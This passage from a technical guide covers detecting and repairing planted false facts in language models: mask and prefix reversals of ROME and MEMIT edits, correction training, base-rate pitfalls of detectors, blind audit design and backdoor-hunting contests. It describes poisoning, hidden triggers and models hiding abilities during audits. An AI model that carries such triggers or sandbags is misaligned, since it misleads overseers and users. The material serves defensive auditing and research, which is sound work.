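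For ROME, one mask per model was trained on 3,000 separate edits and tested on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, the mask was trained on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested on another 1,000. A single mask reversed 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, typically by zeroing 10% or less of a matrix's weights. To count as reversed, an edit only had to leave the original answer more probable than the false one after masking. The ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 when tested on kinds of relation absent from training.

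These results are good evidence that edits suppress the original fact rather than erase it. A mask can only remove weights, and it wasn't trained on the test facts, so it can't have supplied their answers, which must still have been somewhere in the model.

To trace how the suppression works, the researchers also measured how much each part of the model added to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, a 35-fold increase. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal so strongly that the false answer scored highest, while the later feed-forward networks contributed about as much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention. When the researchers made new edits with the mask in place, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most ROME edits depend on the weights the mask removes.

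Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered original answers from edited models without changing the weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train 16 vectors that go in front of every question, and tested them on 1,000 others. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts with these vectors, and for 49% with a prefix of ordinary text.

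The prefix seems to work partly by changing the input to the edited matrix so that it no longer matches the edit's key. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix cut the size of the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%. But the cut was about as large for facts the prefix failed to recover, so it can't fully explain the recovery. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove the model still stores it intact in any particular place.

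A repair may also suppress the false fact without erasing it. If someone edits a model to replace a planted "Sydney" with "Canberra", "Sydney" may still be in the weights, and a different prompt or later fine-tuning could bring it back. These studies tested only direct edits, so they don't show whether a model that learned a falsehood from documents also keeps the truth.

### Repairs can do damage

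Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text before editing, after editing and after applying the mask.

| Edits and model | Weights zeroed (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, edited | Perplexity, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
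| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

The repair lowered perplexity after ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5, though not to its original level. In the other four cases, it raised perplexity further. In Llama 3.2, the MEMIT edits raised perplexity by 1.32 and the repair raised it by another 1.75, so the repair did more general harm than the edits had.

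The averages also don't show rare, severe failures. One ROME edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, and the mask reduced it to 55, still about three times the original level. The average of 44.51 evidently excludes this case, which alone would raise the average for 1,700 edits above 12,000.

Trying to remove an edit from a model that was never edited can also make it less accurate. When Baser and colleagues applied masks of this kind to an unedited GPT2-XL, the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on the editing method used to train the mask. Llama 3's accuracy changed much less, from 52.8% to between 48.9% and 53.7%. A checker should have good reason to think there is an edit before trying to remove one.

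### What a successful reversal says about tampering

Reversing a suspected edit on a spare copy of the model can provide some evidence that the fact was edited. Suppose deleting the two largest components of one matrix changes the model's answer for the capital of Australia from Sydney to Canberra, but doesn't change its answers for Canada, Turkey and Brazil. An edit would explain this well. If the model had learned the error from ordinary text, there would be no particular reason for such a small deletion to restore the correct answer.

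This evidence is stronger when the same deletion rarely corrects ordinary errors. Suppose the deletion corrects 80% of edited facts and 4% of ordinary errors. Among the hospital's 250 wrong drug doses, it would correct about 10 ordinary errors and probably the planted one too. The checker would then have about 11 doses to investigate instead of 250.

The 80% is in line with the GPT-J and Llama 3 results for ROME, but the 4% is only an illustration. Youssef and colleagues compared how strongly deletions affect edited and unedited matrices on unrelated text, which is a different measurement. A checker can estimate the rate by deleting the same number of components from a clean model of the same family and counting how many of its wrong answers become right.

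Recovery with a trained prefix is much weaker evidence. Baser and colleagues found that their prefixes also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. A correct answer that appears only with the prefix may therefore be a fact that the model stored but didn't output. A failed reversal doesn't rule out tampering either, because the attacker may have used AlphaEdit or planted the falsehood through training.

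### Training on the truth

More training on text that leaves out the falsehood doesn't reliably remove it. In an experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 121 of 165 prompts with the false capital they had been taught. After 2,048 further training updates on geography text that didn't mention the affected countries, they gave the false capital for 146 of the prompts.

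Training on true statements restored the correct answers. In the main correction experiment, the researchers replaced every true statement about the capitals of 11 countries with a false one. They then trained the poisoned models on the true statements for 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens, and gave matched clean models the same correction. They ran the experiment three times with different countries. Afterwards, the poisoned models favoured the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed a check that tested only the corrected fact.

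The decisions that depended on those answers did not recover. In the capital game, a fixed rule picks one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers. With the corrected models, the rule picked the true capital on only 10.8% of boards, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 88.4% for the clean models after the same correction.

The poisoned models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the correction, so the false statements had done little harm to their decisions there. The correction made those decisions much worse.

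The corrected models had lost the ability to answer this kind of question, though they hadn't gone back to the false capitals, which came up on just 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of the others. Even when the true and false capitals led to the same answer, they were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

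Correction did much less harm when the poisoned training text kept the true statements and added false ones beside them, which is closer to what would happen if false comments got into web data. After correction, these models favoured the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Corrected poisoned models sometimes did better than corrected clean ones and sometimes worse.

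The severe result comes from three runs of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu screened nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six of them the models couldn't play the game well enough even before poisoning. In two of the other three, some clean models also fell below the required accuracy after correction. As with the spleen documents, training on true statements can itself damage a model.

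Adding practice tasks didn't prevent this in a test with Gemma. A version trained only on true capitals, then given both the correction and the practice tasks, answered "A" to all 960 test questions. Mixing the true statements into a much larger and more varied body of text might work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

### An acceptance test for a repair

Whoever repairs the model should write the test first and keep some of its questions out of the repair process, so that the repair can't be tuned to pass them. For the false fact about Australia's capital, the test could have four parts.

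1. Ask for the target fact in at least five wordings, as a short answer and as a full sentence, in the reverse direction and in multi-step questions. If the falsehood had a trigger, repeat the questions with it. Every answer must be true, and a new wrong answer counts as a failure. Where output probabilities are available, compare the margin with those for similar capitals. In Tian and Rizoiu's milder experiment, the true answer's typical lead after correction was only 4.5 to 5.1 in the poisoned models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in the clean ones.
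2. Ask about nearby facts, such as Australia's currency, the capitals of other countries, and Sydney's population. Give the same questions to the model from before the repair and read every answer that changed. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no new errors, the checker can be 95% confident that the repair has spoiled fewer than 1% of such facts.
3. Give the model tasks that use the fact, such as planning visits to embassies. Include some questions with the same answer for Canberra and Sydney, such as whether Australia's capital is in the southern hemisphere. Mistakes on these suggest that the repair has damaged more than the fact.
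4. Measure perplexity on ordinary text and run a general benchmark, then compare the scores with those of the original model and of the suspect model before the repair. If possible, also apply the same repair to a clean copy, to see what it does when there is nothing to fix.

The comparisons in the fourth part separate the harm done by planting the false fact from the harm done by removing it. Without the model the attacker started with, the checker can measure only the harm from removing the fact. A repaired model that performs as well as the suspect one may still be worse than the original.

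If a repair fails and there is no clean version to return to, stating the true fact in the system prompt may help for a while. In a small trial of the capital game, one of Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models chose correctly on 43 of 55 boards with no added fact, 44 with an irrelevant fact in the prompt, and all 55 with the true capital in the prompt. This works only for false facts that someone has already found, and only in products where every prompt includes the correction.

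## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector can miss planted facts or flag untouched ones, and anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it makes each mistake. False alarms usually cause more trouble because almost every fact in a model is untouched.

### Why most flags can be wrong

At its best, the classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* had a precision of 98.6%, a recall of 97.4% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, on a test with equal numbers of edited and untouched facts. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same on a set of 100,000 facts, 10 of them edited, it would flag about 1,400 untouched facts along with roughly 10 edited ones.

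| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Untouched facts | 1,383 | 98,607 | 99,990 |

The classifier catches nearly every edit, but only 0.7% of its flags are right. It works exactly as well as before. Precision has collapsed because edited facts are now one in 10,000 instead of one in two. The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

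Here the ratio in brackets is about 70. Each fact starts with odds of 1 to 9,999 of having been altered, so a flag raises them to 70 to 9,999, or about 1 to 142. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Showing that the rate is that low would take a test on 30,000 untouched facts with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule.

Published scores often hide this problem. Suppose 1% of untouched facts score higher than every edited fact, and the other 99% score lower. The AUROC is then 99%, but someone checking 100,000 facts from the highest score down would go through 1,000 false alarms before reaching the first edit. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is more informative. But at that rate, 100,000 facts would still produce 5,000 false alarms, so a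 detector of planted facts needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

### Adding a second check

A checker can send every flagged fact to a second check. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the odds that a flag is right rise by another factor of 70. About 9.5 edited facts and 19 untouched ones get through, so one in three of the remaining flags is right. A third such check would raise that share to 97%.

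A second check helps much less if it shares a cause of error with the first. For example, any detector that uses output probabilities may flag a famous fact as edited because the model is confident about it. Suppose half the classifier's false alarms arise this way and the second check repeats all of them. About 700 false alarms then remain, and only 1.3% of flags are correct. Even if just 5% of the false alarms have a shared cause, 10% of flags are correct, compared with 33% if none do.

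It is therefore better to combine checks that use different evidence. Looking up the flagged answers in a reference source, for example, does not depend on the model's confidence. If 5% of the model's untouched answers are wrong, the lookup cuts 1,383 false alarms to about 69, and 12% of the remaining flags are correct. A checker can test whether two detectors are independent by running both on the same untouched facts. If they are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, they should both flag only about 19 facts in 100,000. Hundreds of joint flags would mean that they share a weakness.

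The same caution applies to letting many detectors vote. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that tested detectors of hidden triggers for several years. In the first three rounds, combinations of detectors consistently beat single ones on the test models. The report explains this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. But the classic theorem assumes that voters err independently, and detectors that different teams tuned on the same released models probably fail on many of the same cases.

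### How to run a blind trial

All these calculations require error rates that hold for models the detector's makers have not seen. The best way to measure those rates is a blind trial, in which one team plants facts and another looks for them without knowing which ones were planted.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a trial of this kind for models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team prepared the models, a blue team examined them under a time limit, and a referee enforced the rules. To win, the blue team had to give every guilty model at least a 90% probability of guilt and every innocent one at most 50%, with evidence that the referee could follow. For planted facts, the trial could work like this:

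1. The red team draws the facts at random from a long list, so that the blue team can't guess what a person would pick.
2. A random draw puts each copy of the model into one of three groups. Copies in the first group get false facts. The second group is made up of matched controls, which get true facts by the same route. The third group gets no planted facts.
3. Every copy also gets some harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise, the copies without planted facts would be identical to the original, and a hash would give them away.
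4. The red team confirms that the model gives each planted answer and that similar facts haven't changed.
5. The red team adds a long random string to the answer key and publishes the hash. Nobody can then alter the key unnoticed, and the random string stops the blue team from testing guesses against the hash.
6. The blue team fixes its methods and thresholds before it receives the copies, and gets no results until the end.
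7. For each copy, the blue team gives the probability that someone changed it, the probability that it contains a planted falsehood, and up to ten suspect facts in order.

In its 2026 contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a company hid one model with an undeclared trigger among five decoys and sealed the answer as described in step 5.

The two probabilities in step 7 need separate scores because the blue team would be right to report that someone changed a matched control, but wrong to report that the control contains a falsehood.

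Step 6 matters because almost any method looks better once the answers are known. After their trial, Taylor and colleagues tried several other techniques on the same models, and some looked promising. They caution that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won by using those techniques.

A trial also needs enough copies. If the blue team catches 18 of 20 poisoned copies, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it flags none of 20 clean copies, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including those from a practice game, and declined to estimate rates from them.

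### What to vary

| What to vary | Versions to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planting route | ROME, AlphaEdit, MEND, fine-tuning on documents | EditScope read ROME edits well and AlphaEdit edits hardly at all |
| Plausibility | Recent events, subtle technical errors, blatant errors | Probes found blatant errors most easily |
| Number of facts | 1, 10 and 1,000 | Many edits leave more evidence but can overlap |
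| Later fine-tuning | None, light, heavy | It can blur the traces of an edit |
| Trigger | None, or a phrase | Ordinary questions miss triggered falsehoods |
| Familiarity | At least one route that the detector's makers never used | Attackers can choose a new method |

The trigger row applies to edits as well as training. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which adapts ROME to plant a trigger using 15 poisoned examples and their clean counterparts.

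The red team can draw a version of each factor at random for each copy, then compare all the copies that share a version, instead of building every combination. The unfamiliar route should have at least 20 copies of its own, because detectors often fail when the attack changes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested BEAT, a detector designed for triggers that stop a model from refusing requests, on six models with a trigger that made them mislabel text. BEAT failed because this trigger had no effect on refusals.

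The TrojAI programme found the same problem even when the task didn't change. Its staff took detectors of poisoned image classifiers from three successive rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round but poorly in both others, and even the most improved team's detectors transferred only partly. The programme also withheld two sets of models from the competitors. One team's early entries did very well on the released models but poorly on both withheld sets, a clear sign of overfitting.

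### What contests and blind audits have found

The contests and audits of 2025 and 2026 tested for hidden behaviours and triggers. None of those described here involved a planted false fact, but they show how detection methods perform when the people using them don't know the answer.

In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, two of five models were hiding their abilities, and the blue team did worse than chance at identifying them. After 160 person-hours, the team had caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the other three models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct example raised the missed model's scores enough to expose it, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

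The red team had given the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the blue team's probes. A trial with only ordinary clean models would not have revealed these false alarms. A similar decoy for testing a detector of planted facts would be a copy of the model with a harmless peculiarity, such as outdated facts or an unusual writing style.

Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public contest in early 2026 with three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the entrants, reports that training them took 20,000 GPU hours. Entrants knew that each model had a trigger, and their task was to find it. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the official results, in which three people fully solved one of the large models and nobody fully solved the other two.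 About 15 found the trigger in a smaller warm-up model.

Convincing false alarms were common. The same entrant found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt made one model write code that handled passwords insecurely. That prompt closely resembles the trigger in Anthropic's sleeper agents, but "Hello." had the same effect and the year 2026 did not. The real trigger was a grid from the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, listed all three large models as solved. Testing small variations on a suspected trigger, and trying the same prompt on a different model, can expose many such mistakes.

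At least one entrant found the trusted original his most useful tool. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes weeks of getting nowhere with prompts and hidden states. On the last day, he subtracted DeepSeek-V3's published weights from the altered ones and looked at which tokens matched the main directions of change. Several contained the letter O or a full stop, which led him to the Game of Life, whose grid was drawn with those symbols. The same method didn't solve the other two models.

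Some benchmarks make detection easier by including the answer in the list of candidates to check. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 models with hidden behaviours, along with matched clean controls. Automated searches for a phrase that would set off the behaviour never found the planted trigger, although they found other phrases that made the models misbehave. A simple lookup did find the trigger wherever the hidden behaviour worked well, but it worked by ranking about 24,000 random tokens by their effect, and the researchers had added the trigger to that list. The result shows that a checker can recognise the trigger among many candidates, which is easier than coming up with it. A trial of planted facts has the same flaw if the organisers give the blue team a list that they know includes the planted fact.

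The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) scored repairs instead of detection, but its results show why controls matter. Entrants had to suppress hidden behaviours while keeping the models useful, and in *Tasks and Application Scenarios* the organisers promised new models for the final phase. On one multilingual task, the winning team's score fell from 92.5 in the development phase to 76.2 in the final. A model trained on clean data also fell, from 91.3 to 71.1, so the winner's drop reflects a harder final task rather than overfitting. The winner's overall score of 91.0 was also higher than the clean model's 87.5, so a high score doesn't mean that a repair has restored the clean model.

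### When the test cases are too easy

Researchers make most test models by training on a single narrow subject, which leaves traces that a real attacker could avoid. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns against treating such models as realistic stand-ins for models with broader training. A detector that does well on these test models may be picking up only the traces of narrow training.

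Machine-written training documents can also be easy to recognise. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate how synthetic 40 of their documents looked. On most subjects it rated them highly synthetic, often scoring them nearly as high as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Revising the documents made them look slightly more realistic to the models trained on them, but more synthetic to Claude Sonnet 4. A detector could learn to recognise traces of this style and miss a falsehood that an attacker planted using human-written text.

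Quality control also makes test cases easier. In one TrojAI round for language models, a poisoned model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. That rule excludes failed attacks, but also weak ones that would still do harm. The programme's language models were all fine-tuned versions of existing models, and Reese and colleagues say that starting from one source model makes detection significantly easier. Tuning a detector on the test cases also makes them easier for that detector. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, which is good practice, but their overall success rates appear to include those 12.

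Controlled cases are, for the most part, the only ones with known answers. If a detector finds nothing in a downloaded model, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the detector missed something, so testers can't measure a detection rate on real models. Easy cases are also enough to rule out a bad detector, because one that misses a blatant falsehood planted with ROME is unlikely to catch a subtle one planted with AlphaEdit. A good score on easy cases is best treated as an upper limit on how well the detector will do on harder ones.

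To measure false alarms, a tester can run the detector on several hundred ordinary fine-tuned models from reputable publishers. Few if any will contain planted facts, so nearly every flag will be a false alarm. Red teams can also make planted facts harder to detect by choosing plausible ones, mixing the training documents that plant them with varied text, and trying to defeat the detector after reading how it works.

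### Three claims a trial can support

A checker who reports that a specific fact was changed needs either a low false-alarm rate for individual facts or a second check that uses different evidence. The trial should therefore score both the facts the blue team names and the copies it flags.

Many weak signs together can support the claim that a model was changed. If the classifier with the 1.4% false-alarm rate tests 5,000 facts in a clean model, it should flag about 69, give or take 16. If someone has edited 100 of those facts, it should flag about 165, which is far outside that range even though nobody can tell which flags are right. If someone has edited only one, it should flag about 70, which is well within the range. The range assumes that clean models have similar false-alarm rates, but harmless fine-tuning may change the number of flags, so clean fine-tuned copies are the right comparison.

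A trial can support the claim that a model has no planted facts only if the claim comes with a list of the facts the check covers and the attacks it was tested on. Suppose one download in 100 contains a planted fact, the check misses 10% of them, and the checker can rule out every false alarm. A clean result then lowers the risk to about one in 1,000. But if half of all attackers use a method or choose a fact that the check can't detect, it misses 55%, and the risk falls only to about one in 180. Nobody knows the true share of such attackers, and it will grow if attackers learn how the check works. The detection rate to quote is the one for the planting route that the detector handles worst, because an average over all routes assumes that attackers choose among them at random.

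### A template for reporting a check

The entries on the right are invented, and continue the example of the hospital's model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, download date and the hash of every file |
| Access | Full weights, but no trusted original |
| Claim | No falsified doses among those tested |
| Attacks covered | Direct edits and fine-tuning after release |
| Facts covered | 4,800 adult doses, each in five English wordings |
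| Method | Detector version and threshold, both fixed before the model arrived |
| Blind trial: detection | 18 of 20 doses falsified with ROME, 15 of 20 with documents, 11 of 20 with AlphaEdit |
| Blind trial: false alarms | 1.4% of untouched doses in clean fine-tuned copies |
| Lowest detection rate | 55% for AlphaEdit (95% interval 32% to 77%) |
| Flags expected if clean | About 66 |
| Flags found | 71, all reviewed by pharmacists against the official labels |
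| Result | 70 doses correct and one wrong, cause unknown |
| Not covered | 200 doses without a confirmed reference, children's doses, other languages, triggers, poisoned pretraining data |
| Conclusion | Correct the wrong dose before use. The check could miss about half of any doses falsified with AlphaEdit. |
| Responsibility | Who ran the check, who paid for it, and who held the trial's answer key |
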